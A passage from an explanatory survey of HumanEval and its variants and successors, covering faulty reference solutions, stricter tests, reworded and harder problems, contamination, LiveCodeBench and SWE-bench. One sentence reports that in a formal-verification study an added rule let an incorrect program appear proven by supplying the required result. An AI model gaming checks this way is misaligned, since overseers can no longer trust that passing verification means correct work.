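| WizardCoder-CodeLlama, 34 billion | 73.2% | 64.6% | 8.6 | 12% |
| Phind-CodeLlama, 34 billion | 71.3% | 67.1% | 4.2 | 6% |
| StarCoder | 34.1% | 29.3% | 4.8 | 14% |
| InCoder, 6.7 billion | 15.9% | 12.2% | 3.7 | 23% |

GPT-4 lost the most points because it had the most passing programs. About one in seven of them failed the stricter tests, the same proportion as for the much weaker StarCoder. A GPT-4 program that passed HumanEval was therefore no more likely to be correct than a StarCoder program that passed.

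WizardCoder and Phind, two open models based on CodeLlama, moved ahead of ChatGPT on HumanEval+. Liu and colleagues conclude that weak tests can lead to wrong rankings. That is plausible in general, but WizardCoder leads by only two problems and Phind by six. WizardCoder also loses its lead when the models answer at higher temperatures and scores are averaged over many samples. ChatGPT then scores 62.5% on HumanEval+ and WizardCoder 54.5%, although WizardCoder's figure is the best of four temperatures. Phind stays ahead with 67.0%, but by this measure it already led ChatGPT on the original tests.

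### Errors in HumanEval's own solutions

While rewriting the reference solutions, Liu and colleagues found defects in 18 of the originals, or 11%. Ten had faulty logic, five failed on special cases such as an empty list, and three were too slow. Item 124 asks whether a date is valid, and its solution contains this condition:

```python
if month in [4, 6, 9, 11] and day < 1 or day > 30:
    return False
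```

Python groups `and` before `or`, so the function rejects the 31st of every month, including 31 December. A pair of brackets would fix it. None of the original tests exposes the error.

The original HumanEval harness compares a model's output with answers stored in the tests, so a faulty reference solution does not by itself distort the score. But it causes problems for anyone who uses the solution to generate new tests or train a model.

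A later audit found nearly the same number of faulty solutions. Farrag (2026), in *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?*, ran the original solutions on a recent version of HumanEval+. Seventeen of the 164 failed, and four could not be assessed. The solution to item 141 passed, but Farrag found a defect in it.

The audit also included a deliberately broken version of each solution, which measures more directly how many errors the tests miss. Of the 164 broken versions, 12 passed the tests supplied with these programs. Five passed HumanEval+, but four of those five turned out to meet the written requirements. HumanEval+ is therefore very good at detecting planted bugs, though a model's own mistakes may be subtler.

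The docstrings contain errors too. Item 47 asks for the median of a list and gives the median of [-10, 4, 6, 1000, 10, 20] as 15, when it is 8. A scaffold that runs the docstring's examples would therefore reject a correct solution. Koohestani, de Bekker and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking AI Models in Software Engineering*, report that ChatGPT repeated the wrong median when they asked it about this task in December 2023. They take this as a sign that the model had seen the item in training, which is reasonable unless their question contained the wrong figure.

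### HumanEvalNext

Koohestani and colleagues reviewed all 164 items by hand and published a repaired version called HumanEvalNext. They corrected the solutions and descriptions and stated the type of every input, which the original does for only the first 30 items. They also increased the number of assertions from 1,325 to 2,551 and reduced the number of items with fewer than five assertions from 34 to two. The work took more than 100 hours. An independent reviewer then spent another 16 hours checking it, which led to more tests for 9% of the items and a redesign of 1%.

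Ten open models scored an average of 31.2 points lower on HumanEvalNext than on HumanEval, and 11.3 points lower on HumanEval+. Besides repairing HumanEval's problems, the HumanEvalNext researchers made them harder by adding special cases and changing some of the tasks, partly to counter leakage and saturation. The 31-point drop therefore doesn't measure the share of HumanEval passes that were undeserved, because the effect of the repairs can't be separated from the effect of the added difficulty.

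CodeQwen1.5 also distorts the averages. It fell from 87.2% on HumanEval to 45.7% on HumanEval+ and 11.0% on HumanEvalNext. HumanEval+ contains the same problems as HumanEval, and no other model lost more than 17.4 points on it. The 87.2% may come from a different version of CodeQwen1.5, such as one trained for chat, or from a different prompt. Without CodeQwen1.5, the average loss is 26.2 points on HumanEvalNext and 7.9 on HumanEval+.

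A lower score does not prove that a test is better. In a second experiment, Koohestani and colleagues had o3-mini repeat the whole revision automatically. Two reviewers rated the result at least as good as the manual version, but the ten models averaged 21.6% on it, down from 38.8% on the manual version. The researchers noticed that some of the automatic version's reference solutions made unintended assumptions. Tests based on such assumptions would fail correct programs, which may account for part of the drop.

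### The remaining gap for recent models

Jiang and colleagues report that GPT-5.1, an OpenAI model from late 2025, scored 95.12% on HumanEval and 87.20% on HumanEval+. It solved 156 problems under the original tests and 143 under the stricter ones, a drop of 13, compared with a drop of 20 for GPT-4 in 2023.

Some other results in the same table are less believable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the highest HumanEval score, 98.17%, but scores only 77.44% on HumanEval+, a loss of 34 problems. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, a far smaller model, scores higher on HumanEval+, at 79.88%. As with GPT-4.1's 78.88%, the harness may have misread some of Claude's answers, and it could have done the same with GPT-5.1's.

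HumanEval+ remains useful for small models. In *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), four coding models with seven or eight billion parameters scored between 34.1% and 78.0% on it.

The strongest models' remaining failures may not be programming errors. Stricter tests often include cases that the docstring never mentions, such as what to return for an empty string. A model can write a sensible program and still fail because the reference solution handles such a case differently. Preconditions remove clearly invalid inputs, but they do not help when the description does not specify the output for a valid one.

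*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) collected 110 programs by Claude Haiku 4.5 that passed the original tests of HumanEval or MBPP but failed the added tests. Two language models judged whether each problem's description settled the answer that the test expected, and in 68 cases (62%) they agreed that it did not. No human checked these judgments, and one of the models had also designed the study. MBPP's descriptions may be vaguer than HumanEval's, so the share for HumanEval alone could be lower.

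A follow-up experiment makes the figure more credible. Dong had a model add the missing rule to the description in 32 of these unclear cases. The model had the inputs on which the program failed but not the expected outputs. Its rule completely contradicted the tests in 23 cases. Earlier reviewers had missed these cases entirely, so they are not typical, but they show that a reader who knows which input matters may still be unable to guess the expected answer.

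Farrag's audit gives a lower estimate. Farrag examined 30 disputed programs from HumanEval and two similar sets, nearly all of them reference solutions that had failed stricter tests or a counterexample. Nineteen had real defects. In the other 11 (37%), the program was not clearly at fault, because the description did not fully specify the input or the answer in eight cases and the test expected a wrong answer in three.

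If either share applied to GPT-5.1's 13 lost items, between five and eight of them would be due to flaws in the benchmark. This is a rough guess because both figures come from other programs and several sets of problems. A stronger model probably makes fewer plain mistakes, so unclear items would make up a larger share of its failures.

Not all of GPT-5.1's failures on HumanEval+ can be blamed on impossible tests. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.07% in Jiang and colleagues' table, so it failed 13 items, compared with GPT-5.1's 21. Gemini therefore passed at least eight of the items that GPT-5.1 failed, though it may have guessed the intended reading of some or seen the published solutions.

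The stricter tests also have faults. For example, Dong excluded item 32 because its reference solution failed the item's tests in the study's software. In *Where Do LLMs Still Struggle?*, Sharifloo, Heydari and colleagues (2025) inspected 114 tasks that models consistently fail, taken from four benchmarks. They found that some failures reflected recurring weaknesses in the models, and others came from complications in the tasks.

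Formal proof is stricter than any number of tests, since it can cover every valid input. In *From Verification Failures to Reusable Guidance for Coding Agents* (2026), AI agents wrote programs for all 164 HumanEval items, along with formal specifications and proofs that the programs met them. After two repairs, all 164 passed a final audit by AI. The researchers had already used HumanEval to develop their instructions and tools, so this is not a fair test score. The audits were necessary because a proof can be valid without showing that the program is correct. In one case, an added rule bypassed an incorrect program and supplied the required result. Proof also doesn't resolve an unclear docstring, because someone still has to decide what the specification should require.

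### What more tests cannot fix

Stricter tests remove false passes, but a correct solution passes them whether the model memorised it or worked it out. Farrag's audit implies that a model reciting every original reference solution word for word would pass at least 143 items of HumanEval+, or 87.2%. GPT-5.1 has the same score. The match is a coincidence, not evidence that GPT-5.1 memorised anything, but a score at this level doesn't rule out memorisation. The corrected solutions have been public since 2023, so a newer model could score even higher from memory.

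The extra tests in HumanEval+ don't make the score less dependent on the prompt either. o3-mini scored from 59.8% to 91.5% on HumanEval+ under different prompts.

More tests also do not widen the range of skills that the benchmark covers. A model still writes one short function at a time from a description someone else wrote, and 764 tests of a function that finds common elements measure only whether that function works. Covering other skills, or checking whether a model can solve a problem it has not seen, requires changing the problems.

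## Rewriting the problems: new wording, harder tasks and other languages

A model that has only memorised a HumanEval problem may fail it after someone renames the function or puts the task into a different story, but a model that can program should still solve it. Researchers have made many variants of HumanEval for this reason, and models nearly always score lower on them. But rewriting can also make a problem vaguer or harder, so interpreting a lower score requires knowing what changed.

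### The same task in other words

*ReCode* (2022) describes an early test of this kind, which changes prompts in ways meant to keep the task the same. *CodeFort* (2024), a paper on training models to cope with them, lists changes such as replacing words in the docstring with synonyms, changing a function's name from `snake_case` to `camelCase` and, in prompts that contain part of a solution, renaming variables or splitting a line of code in two. *ReCode* made five random versions of the items for each type of change and tested three families of models: CodeGen, InCoder and GPT-J.

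An item counted as solved only if the model solved all five versions. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), which reports the same experiments, calls this measure very strict. A model with an 80% chance of solving each version, whatever the wording, would solve all five only 33% of the time, so a low score does not necessarily mean that the wording matters.

In *Top Leaderboard Ranking = Top Coding Proficiency, Always?*, Xia, Deng and Zhang (2024) had GPT-4 write a longer and a shorter version of every docstring. Models tuned to follow instructions lost 3.4% of their score on the longer versions and 4.0% on the shorter ones, while base models gained 0.5% and 2.1%. For a model that starts at 75%, a 4% loss is three percentage points, or about five problems.

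Xia and colleagues suspect that the tuned models had overfitted to the exact wording of HumanEval's descriptions. Flaws in the rewritten text are a less likely explanation, because both kinds of model received the same versions. But tuned models also start with higher scores, so when new wording changes the results on a few borderline problems, they have more passes that could become failures and fewer failures that could become passes.

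### Deleted requirements, vaguer words and typing errors

In the newest and widest study of rewording, *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness*, Akli, Cordy and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on HumanEval and on 1,055 problems from LiveCodeBench. This study is separate from the search for rewriting rules. It used GPT-5-mini to alter each problem in three ways.

Item 5, for example, asks for a function called `intersperse` that inserts a given number between every two neighbouring elements of a list. One altered version omits where the number should go and asks only for it to be inserted into the list. Another uses vaguer words and names, changing `intersperse` to `place_between` and calling the number a "filler". The third adds typing errors and drops some punctuation.

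Each model answered every version once, at temperature zero. These are the original scores and the changes in percentage points for some of the models:

| Model | HumanEval | Requirement deleted | Vaguer wording | Formatting noise | LiveCodeBench | Requirement deleted | Vaguer wording | Formatting noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 96.3% | −9.7 | −7.3 | −3.0 | 52.5% | −4.0 | 0 | +0.7 |
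| Claude Sonnet 4 | 95.7% | −9.7 | −6.7 | 0 | 51.1% | −1.5 | −1.2 | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 85.4% | −12.2 | −1.3 | +1.2 | 32.0% | −1.4 | −0.3 | −0.8 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 72.6% | −15.3 | −12.2 | −3.7 | 16.3% | −0.3 | −1.5 | −1.1 |
| StarCoder2-15B | 65.9% | −14.7 | −11.6 | −3.1 | 6.8% | +1.2 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
| Average of all ten | 73.1% | −11.8 | −7.1 | −1.5 | 24.4% | −0.9 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

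(The −1.5 is the average that Akli and colleagues state. The ten results they list average −1.05.)

Akli and colleagues conclude that models depend on memorised surface forms of the HumanEval items. They attribute the stability on LiveCodeBench to its longer problem statements, which repeat the same information in the description, the input limits and the worked examples. Their data don't support either conclusion very well.

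The largest drop is the weakest evidence of memorisation. Once a requirement is removed, several functions may fit the description, but only one passes the hidden tests. A model that had memorised the item could restore the missing requirement, as the commercial model tested by Matton and colleagues did when it completed the definition of a "happy" string. Memorisation should therefore make this drop smaller. Akli and colleagues make this point in the study's limitations, calling the drops a lower bound because some models may recall the solutions.

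However, not every deletion makes the task ambiguous. In item 5, the example still shows where the number goes. Wu and Fard (2024), in *HumanEvalComm*, altered all 164 descriptions by hand and found it very hard to make them ambiguous, because the examples and the function's name so often reveal what the function should do. The 11.8 points therefore mix tasks that no one could solve reliably with tasks where the model missed a remaining clue, and the study doesn't separate the two.

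Vaguer wording is a fairer test, since a careful reader can usually still work out the task. On HumanEval, Akli and colleagues also tested the vaguer descriptions with the original function names. The vaguer descriptions lowered scores by 3.9 points on average, and changing the names as well lowered them by another 3.2. The effect of the new names varied a lot between models. DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B lost 9.1 points, while CodeLlama-34B gained 3.6. Claude Sonnet 4 lost 7.3 points from the new names and nothing from the new descriptions, as we would expect of a model that recognises problems by name. But a name like `intersperse` describes the task exactly, so replacing it removes information. Typing errors also lowered scores less than we would expect if models depended on the exact text.

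The comparison with LiveCodeBench is also limited by StarCoder2-15B's low starting score. The model originally solved 6.8% of the LiveCodeBench problems, so it could not have lost 14.7 points. GPT-5-mini started with a higher score, and deleting a requirement lowered its score by 10% on HumanEval and 8% on LiveCodeBench.

Counts of the individual problems that models lost and gained are more revealing. Added up over all ten models, they come to this:

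| Change | Share of solved HumanEval items lost | Share of solved LiveCodeBench problems lost | LiveCodeBench problems gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirement deleted | 20% | 15% | 294 |
| Vaguer wording | 16% | 17% | 411 |
| Formatting noise | – | 13% | 296 |

(The last row is what remains of the study's totals after subtracting the other two changes. It agrees with the average change of −0.4 points.)

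Vaguer wording broke about the same share of working solutions on both benchmarks. The LiveCodeBench scores held steady because the models had failed three-quarters of the problems, leaving thousands of failures that could turn into passes, while HumanEval had few. The longer statements may have given some protection against a deleted requirement, but they gave no visible protection against vaguer wording.

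Akli and colleagues traced many of the gains to misleading cues. In one problem about exchanging currencies between countries, the model worked backwards from the last country and got the wrong answer. When "currency" became "resource", it worked forwards and passed. The explanation is plausible for that problem, but typing errors, which remove no misleading cue, led to as many gains as deleting a requirement did.

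The researchers also point to the 69 problems where at least two models improved with vaguer wording, and the 27 where at least two improved with a deleted requirement. If each model's gains had fallen at random among the 1,055 problems, we would expect about 58 and 31 such problems. Most of the gains therefore seem to be borderline cases, where any change to the prompt would have changed the result.

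A steady score would not prove that a model had never seen the problems, either. Zhao and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Coder on part of two benchmarks and examined its solutions to the leaked problems. They report that exposure can bring a model's approach closer to the reference solution without making it copy the text. Such an advantage could remain after the problems are reworded.

### Problems from templates and generators

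A single rewritten test becomes as well known as the original once its makers publish it, so some researchers have developed ways to produce many versions of each problem.

Bradbury and More (2024), in *Addressing Data Leakage in HumanEval Using Combinatorial Test Design*, reword HumanEval problems using templates with interchangeable parts. The first HumanEval problem is to check whether any two numbers in a list are closer together than a threshold. In the template, the list can hold numbers, float values or measurements, and the threshold can also be called a minimum distance or a tolerance. The things compared can be values, elements or data points. With three options for each part, there are 27 possible wordings. They choose among these with a software-testing technique that covers many combinations of options with few cases.

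They made five versions of ten items, a set they call HumanEval_T, and measured the share of tests passed:

| Model | Original items | Average of five versions | Lowest and highest version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 80.0% | 75.9% | 65.3% and 83.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% and 85.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.5% | 86.2% | 72.2% and 95.8% |
| Llama 3.1 | 93.7% | 79.7% | 75.0% and 90.0% |

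Bradbury and More think leakage is the likely cause of the drops, though they call the results inconclusive. With ten items, a seven-point drop is smaller than the drop from failing every test for one item. The five versions were supposed to be interchangeable, yet Claude's score varies by 24 points between them, about twice its average drop. Each version also has its own hand-written tests, and some may be stricter than HumanEval's.

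*DyCodeEval* (Chen, Pusarla and Ray, 2025) uses language models to invent a new setting for each problem while keeping the required algorithm the same. One HumanEval problem asks for a function that splits a string into words separated by commas or spaces. In a generated version, the developer of a recommendation system has to split users' posts into words to find keywords. The original solution still works, so the original tests can grade the answers.

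The procedure has four steps. A model first proposes settings, such as banking or health care, and the software picks one at random. The software then infers the type of each input from the values in the tests, and the model gives each input a meaning in that setting, such as a user's post. Next, the model rewrites the problem to match. Finally, the model checks that the new text keeps the original task and that the old solution still fits. If either check fails, the process starts again. People also checked the results.

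With 50 settings and 50 contexts for each, an item has $N = 2{,}500$ possible versions, even before counting differences in phrasing. If the draws are random, the chance that none of $M$ later versions repeats the first is

$$\left(1-\frac{1}{N}\right)^{M}$$

For 100 later versions, the figure is 96%, so a tester can make a new set for each evaluation with little risk that a model has seen the exact text.

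To test whether this defeats memorisation, the researchers trained small models on the original items. The table gives pass@3 for these models and for two others they did not train this way. For the rewritten items, each of the three attempts is at a different version of the problem.

| Model | Original items | Rewritten items |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 22% | 17% |
| The same, trained on the items | 82% | 13% |
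| Llama 3.2 3B | 35% | 31% |
| The same, trained on the items | 88% | 24% |
| CodeLlama 13B | 48% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72% | 64% |

Training on the items raised scores on the original versions by 53 to 60 points but lowered scores on the rewritten ones. This is good evidence that a new setting can remove the benefit of verbatim memorisation, at least in small models. It might not remove the benefit of heavier exposure, since the CodeLlama models that Yang and colleagues trained on paraphrases also did much better on the original wording.

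A drop of five or ten points is much weaker evidence, since models with no deliberate exposure lost that much too. The generated texts are longer, and Chen, Pusarla and Ray say some contain so much information that they could confuse the reader. Some are also wrong. In a manual check, 95% of the problems written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet were consistent with the originals, but only 83% of those written by the cheaper Claude 3.5 Haiku were. Even at Sonnet's rate, about eight problems in a set of 164 would be faulty.

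The researchers also found that ordinary models' scores on the original and rewritten items lie close to a straight line. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B fell outside the 95% band around that line, scoring higher on the originals than its score on the rewritten items would predict, and the researchers suspect contamination. If 95% of uncontaminated models fall within the band, there is nearly an even chance that at least one of a dozen will fall outside it. But the same model was also an outlier on MBPP, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Training on similar exercises could produce the same pattern even if the training data contained none of the test items.

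### Making the problems harder

EvoEval, the test suite by Xia and colleagues, goes beyond rewording. They had GPT-4 turn HumanEval items into new problems of five kinds, with 100 problems of each. HumanEval has an item on counting the vowels in a string, for example, and these are its descendants:

- Difficult: the function also receives a custom list of vowels.
- Creative: the function creates an alias, by rules about vowels and consonants.
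- Subtle: only lowercase vowels count.
- Combined: the function returns the vowels in the names of planets, in order of their orbits, which merges two items.
- Tool use: the function finds how often each vowel occurs, and the prompt supplies a helper that recognises vowels.

GPT-4 also wrote the reference solutions. It solved each new problem twice, and if the two programs gave different outputs, it revised the description and tried again. The researchers then checked every problem by hand.

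The average score of the 51 models was 39.4% lower than on HumanEval, in relative terms. The drop was 78.1% for combined problems and 58.7% for difficult ones, but only about 5% for subtle changes and for tool use. Some of the individual scores are:

| Model | HumanEval | Difficult | Subtle | Combined | Tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 83.5% | 50% | 82% | 45% | 69% |
| GPT-4 | 82.3% | 52% | 76% | 53% | 68% |
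| Claude 3 | 82.3% | 50% | 81% | 42% | 69% |
| ChatGPT | 76.8% | 33% | 70% | 33% | 64% |
| WizardCoder-1.1 | 73.8% | 48% | 66% | 20% | 64% |
| OpenChat | 71.3% | 33% | 62% | 14% | 43% |

OpenChat was 12th on HumanEval but 38th on tool use, and WizardCoder-1.1 rose from 10th to 4th on the difficult problems. With 100 problems and a score near 50%, the standard error is five points, so the differences between the top three models on the difficult problems are too small to rank them. GPT-4's lead on the combined problems may be real. GPT-4 may also have had an advantage, because a reference solution it wrote probably reflects its interpretation wherever the problem description was unclear.

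Xia and colleagues regard a high HumanEval score with a low EvoEval score as a possible sign of leakage. For the difficult and combined problems, greater difficulty is enough to explain the general drop. The subtle changes are better for detecting memorisation because they keep the difficulty roughly constant but make the memorised answer wrong. On the same 100 seed items, models scored 24% lower after the change. The 5% figure above is smaller because it compares the changed items with all 164 originals, which are harder on average than these 100. A model that had memorised the vowel item, for example, would count capital letters too. Checking whether the wrong answers solve the original problem would show how often this happened, which can't be determined from the score alone.

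Xia and colleagues also combined pairs of problems without adding new logic. In one combination, the model has to add two numbers and then return the product of the sum's odd digits. GPT-4 could solve both parts separately in 1,018 of these pairs, and it solved the combined problem in 766 (75%) of them. This is clearer evidence of a weakness than the drop on the difficult problems, because GPT-4 could already solve the parts. Some combined problems may still be unclear. In the example above, the second half of the description refers to a positive integer, but the sum of two numbers need not be positive or an integer.

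*HumanEval Pro and MBPP Pro* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) tests a similar skill. The model receives a HumanEval problem and a harder, related one, and has to solve the first and use its own solution in the second. DeepSeek-V2.5, an open model, drafted the harder problems and their solutions. Only 64% of its solutions worked at first, and the researchers corrected the rest by hand.

Yu and colleagues ran the test both with and without a worked example in the prompt:

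| Model | HumanEval | HumanEval Pro | HumanEval Pro with an example |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 97.6% | 76.2% | 84.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, tuned | 92.7% | 70.1% | 80.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 92.1% | 72.6% | 79.9% |
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 75.0% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 90.2% | 77.4% | 82.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, base | 65.9% | 61.6% | 67.1% |

(The text of the paper gives o1-mini's HumanEval score as 96.2%.)

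The tuned Qwen model ranks second on HumanEval and seventh on HumanEval Pro, but rises to third on HumanEval Pro when given one example. Its low rank therefore came more from the unfamiliar format than from difficulty building on its own code. GPT-4o's errors also suggest that format mattered. Of its 41 failures without an example, 28 were wrong answers. The other 13 were crashes, some of them caused by using a function the program never defined. Asking the model to reason first reduced both kinds of error and raised its score to 78.0%.

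Yu and colleagues also find that instruction tuning raised the Qwen model's score by 26.8 points on HumanEval but only 8.5 on HumanEval Pro. They conclude that current tuning does little for the skill HumanEval Pro tests. But the base model's HumanEval score of 65.9% is suspiciously low, because the same model solved 67.1% of the harder HumanEval Pro problems. Its prompt included an example on HumanEval Pro but not on HumanEval. Part of the HumanEval gain probably came from the tuned model answering in a usable form more often.

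A drop on HumanEval Pro also reflects both the need to reuse code and the difficulty of the second problem. EvoEval's tool-use problems separate these causes better, because Xia and colleagues ran them with and without the helper functions. Models averaged 28.6% without the helpers and about 52% with them, so they could clearly use functions that someone else had written. Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so the sizes of these gaps are a poor guide to how far current models' scores would fall.

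### Other programming languages

MultiPL-E extends HumanEval and MBPP to 18 programming languages. HumanEval-X covers HumanEval's 164 problems in C++, Go, Java and JavaScript as well as the original Python, for a total of 820 tasks, according to Caballar and Stryker in *What is HumanEval?*. HumanEval-XL varies both the programming language and the human language of the descriptions. The algorithm stays the same across versions, so a lower score in another language should reflect how well the model knows that language.

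Muennighoff, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *OctoPack*, extended HumanEval to six programming languages and three kinds of work. GPT-4 had these scores on the result, HumanEvalPack:

| Language | Writing code | Repairing code | Explaining code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 86.6% | 47.0% | 64.6% |
| JavaScript | 82.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Java | 81.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% |
| C++ | 78.7% | 47.6% | 38.4% |
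| Go | 72.6% | 50.6% | 58.5% |
| Rust | 67.1% | 43.3% | 42.7% |

GPT-4 wrote Rust much less reliably than Python. Rust is rarer in training data (1.2% of StarCoder's, for example), and its compiler rejects many programs that would run in a more permissive language. If GPT-4 had memorised only the Python solutions, that would also widen the gap. Repair scores vary much less between languages, probably because the model starts from a nearly complete function in the right language.

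### Repairing, explaining and asking questions

For the repair task, Muennighoff and colleagues put a small bug into every reference solution by hand. In the first item, they removed a call to `abs`, the function that drops a minus sign. The model receives the faulty function and its unit tests and must return a corrected version. The most common failures were returning the function unchanged and adding new bugs.

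It is surprising that GPT-4 could write 86.6% of the functions and repair only 47.0%. The two tasks provide different information, though. The repair prompt leaves out the docstring, so the model has to infer the function's purpose from the code and the tests. The lower score shows that a model can write short functions well and still be poor at this kind of repair, but the gap of 40 points is not a pure measure of debugging skill. (Muennighoff and colleagues also made an easier version with the docstring in place of the tests.)

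Explanations are harder to grade automatically, so the researchers have the model explain a correct function, then ask the same model to rewrite the function from its explanation alone. They run the tests on the rewritten function. To stop the model from copying the code into its explanation, they delete any stretch of 20 or more characters that matches the solution. They also limit the explanation to the length of the original docstring.

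A failure can come from either step. A good explanation gets no credit if the model then writes bad code, or if the length limit cuts off the last requirement. StarCoder scored zero because it produced more code when asked for an explanation. That is a limitation in an assistant, but it doesn't show whether the model can interpret code.

HumanEvalComm, Wu and Fard's set of 762 altered problem descriptions, tests whether a model asks for more information when it needs it. One of the original problems is to write a function that adds 1 to every number in a list. In the ambiguous version, the elements are to be increased "by a number". The inconsistent version keeps the 1 in its description, but its examples add 2. The incomplete version breaks off after "incremented" and has no examples. The model can write code or ask questions. If it asks questions, GPT-3.5 answers them using the original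 description, and the model tries again.

Wu and Fard count a reply without code as asking a question. ChatGPT, CodeLlama and CodeQwen1.5 replied this way less than 20% of the time, DeepSeek Coder 31% and DeepSeek Chat 38%. For most of the models, pass@1 was 35% to 52% lower, in relative terms, than on the original problems.

That drop has little to do with programming skill, since the descriptions no longer contain everything the tests require. A model that passes without asking may have guessed correctly or memorized the item. The share of responses that ask questions is more relevant to what Wu and Fard want to measure, but it is also flawed. Asking is unnecessary in the ambiguous version above, where the examples still show that the number is 1. DeepSeek Chat also often left out the formatting that marks code, so some of its apparent questions may have been unmarked code. So many of its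 original answers failed because of the missing formatting that its score rose on the altered items.

Wu and Fard also tested a scaffold called Okanagan, in which GPT-3.5 writes a first version of the code, looks for anything unclear, and revises the code after receiving answers. Okanagan raised the share of replies with questions by 58 percentage points and pass@1 by 8. The models they tested are small or old, and newer ones may ask questions more readily.

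### What the variants inherit

Every variant starts from the same 164 items, so a model that knows those items well often has an advantage. The first half of each HumanEval Pro task is the original problem. In the repair task, a model that remembers the reference solution can write it out. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the range of the old problems limits the range of their new ones.

Multiplying the items also adds less precision than the larger number suggests. If a set has m versions of each of n items, and the results on two versions of the same item have a correlation of ρ, the set is about as informative as

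$$\frac{nm}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent problems. With five versions of 164 items and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to 273 problems, a third of the apparent 820.

Published variants can also end up in training data, as HumanEval did. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists a canary string among its precautions. This is an unusual piece of text that lets others recognise the test and filter it out, but it only works if everyone looks for it. *SR-Eval* (2025), a test in which the requirements change step by step, uses recent public problems and excludes any that might have leaked, but still lists leakage as a threat to its results.

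Generating new versions for every evaluation avoids most of this, but Bradbury and More point out that changing the test each time makes it harder to compare new results with old ones. Older models would have to be retested on the new versions, which is impossible once a company has withdrawn them.

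## Fresh problems and real repositories

Some researchers regularly add new problems to a test and record their dates, so that it includes problems too recent to be in a model's training data. Others take tasks from real software projects, mainly to test more than writing a single function.

### Contest problems with dates

Websites such as LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces regularly hold programming contests with new problems. For *LiveCodeBench*, Jain, Han and colleagues (2025) collected 612 problems from these contests, held between May 2023 and August 2024, and recorded the date of each contest. Testers score a model only on problems from after its training cutoff, or after its release if the developer has not disclosed a cutoff, and can use problems from later contests to test later models.

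In one problem, the program must count the elements, including repeats, that occur most often in a list of positive integers. In [1, 3, 3, 4, 4], both 3 and 4 occur twice, so the answer is 4. The model receives the problem with a few examples, and its program has to pass the hidden tests, which average more than 18 per problem. Jain and colleagues left out problems with several correct answers, because comparing outputs would fail some correct programs. They also left out problems that were probably too hard for even the best models.

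The dates can also reveal leakage. A DeepSeek base model with 33 billion parameters solved about 60% of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from that September. GPT-4o's score dropped after November 2023, its official cutoff. Harder contests probably don't explain these drops, since the scores of GPT-4-Turbo and Mistral Large held steady over the months. The drops were also mainly on LeetCode, while scores on AtCoder problems stayed fairly stable, so the models had probably trained on LeetCode solutions specifically.

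Using only recent problems makes scores less precise. Two months of contests yield about 40 LeetCode problems, so a score near 50% has a standard error of about eight points. A drop from 60% to almost nothing is far too large to be due to chance, but a ten-point gap between two new models could be.

### Models that did well only on the old test

Jain and colleagues compared models' scores on HumanEval+ and on the easy LiveCodeBench contest problems from September 2023 to May 2024. The correlation was 0.72, and the models fell into two groups. Base models and the closed models of large companies scored about the same on both tests. Many fine-tuned open models did well on HumanEval+ but poorly on LiveCodeBench.

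The smallest of DeepSeek's fine-tuned models, with 1.3 billion parameters, scored 60% on HumanEval+ and 26% on the easy contest problems. It beat Command R+, a model about a hundred times larger, on HumanEval+ but scored well below it on the contest problems. CodeQwen and a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model beat Claude 3 Sonnet on HumanEval+ but trailed it by more than 20 points on the contest problems.

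The researchers see this as a sign of overfitting to HumanEval. The difference between the groups is better evidence than the first group's equal scores, because Jain and colleagues used HumanEval scores as a rough guide when deciding which contest problems to call easy. If contest problems just required another skill, we would expect the base models to do worse on them too. Fine-tuning in general doesn't explain the difference either, since companies also fine-tune their closed models. The most likely cause is the open developers' fine-tuning data, which often included many short exercises like HumanEval's.

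The pattern does not show whether that data contained copies of the test items or only similar exercises. The fine-tuning did raise the LiveCodeBench scores of three of the larger open models by between 7 and 10 points. As with phi-1, the models improved, but by less than their HumanEval scores suggested.

Kadam (2026) found another difference between old and new problems in *Beyond Passing Tests*, which re-ran ten techniques for making generated code more readable, faster or more secure. Almost all of them lowered the HumanEval+ scores of the two models that had done best without them, in one case by 9.94 points. On problems from contests held after every model's training cutoff, none of the techniques changed the score by more than the margin of error. Kadam attributes much of the loss on HumanEval+ to contamination and to scores near the ceiling. If a model already remembers a correct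 answer, reworking it cannot raise the score but can lower it. But if the models solved few of the contest problems to begin with, their scores there also had less room to fall.

LiveCodeBench has three tasks besides code writing: repairing a program after an error, predicting a program's output, and predicting the correct output from the problem description alone. The models' scores on any two of the four tasks had a correlation above 0.88, so the models rank in mostly the same order on the extra tasks as on code writing.

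Jain and colleagues acknowledge that contest problems may not reflect how people use language models. BigCodeBench, released in 2024, is closer to ordinary work. The model still writes one function at a time, but it has to use existing Python libraries for jobs such as analysing data. Neither test requires the model to change a large program that someone else wrote.

### An issue, a repository and hidden tests

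SWE-bench, released in 2023, does require this. Its tasks are problems that programmers have already fixed in 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. The model receives the project's code from before the fix and the text of the issue, a user's report of a fault or request for a change. It then has to edit the code.

There are two sets of hidden tests. The first set fails on the old code and passes once the issue is fixed. The second passes before and after a correct fix, so it catches changes that break something else. A task counts as solved only if every test in both sets passes.

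In one task, a user reports that a tool for diagramming Python programs ignores type hints, which are notes stating what kind of value a variable holds. The model has to find the code responsible and decide how to change it. HumanEval leaves the model little of this work, because each prompt gives the function's signature and describes what it should do.

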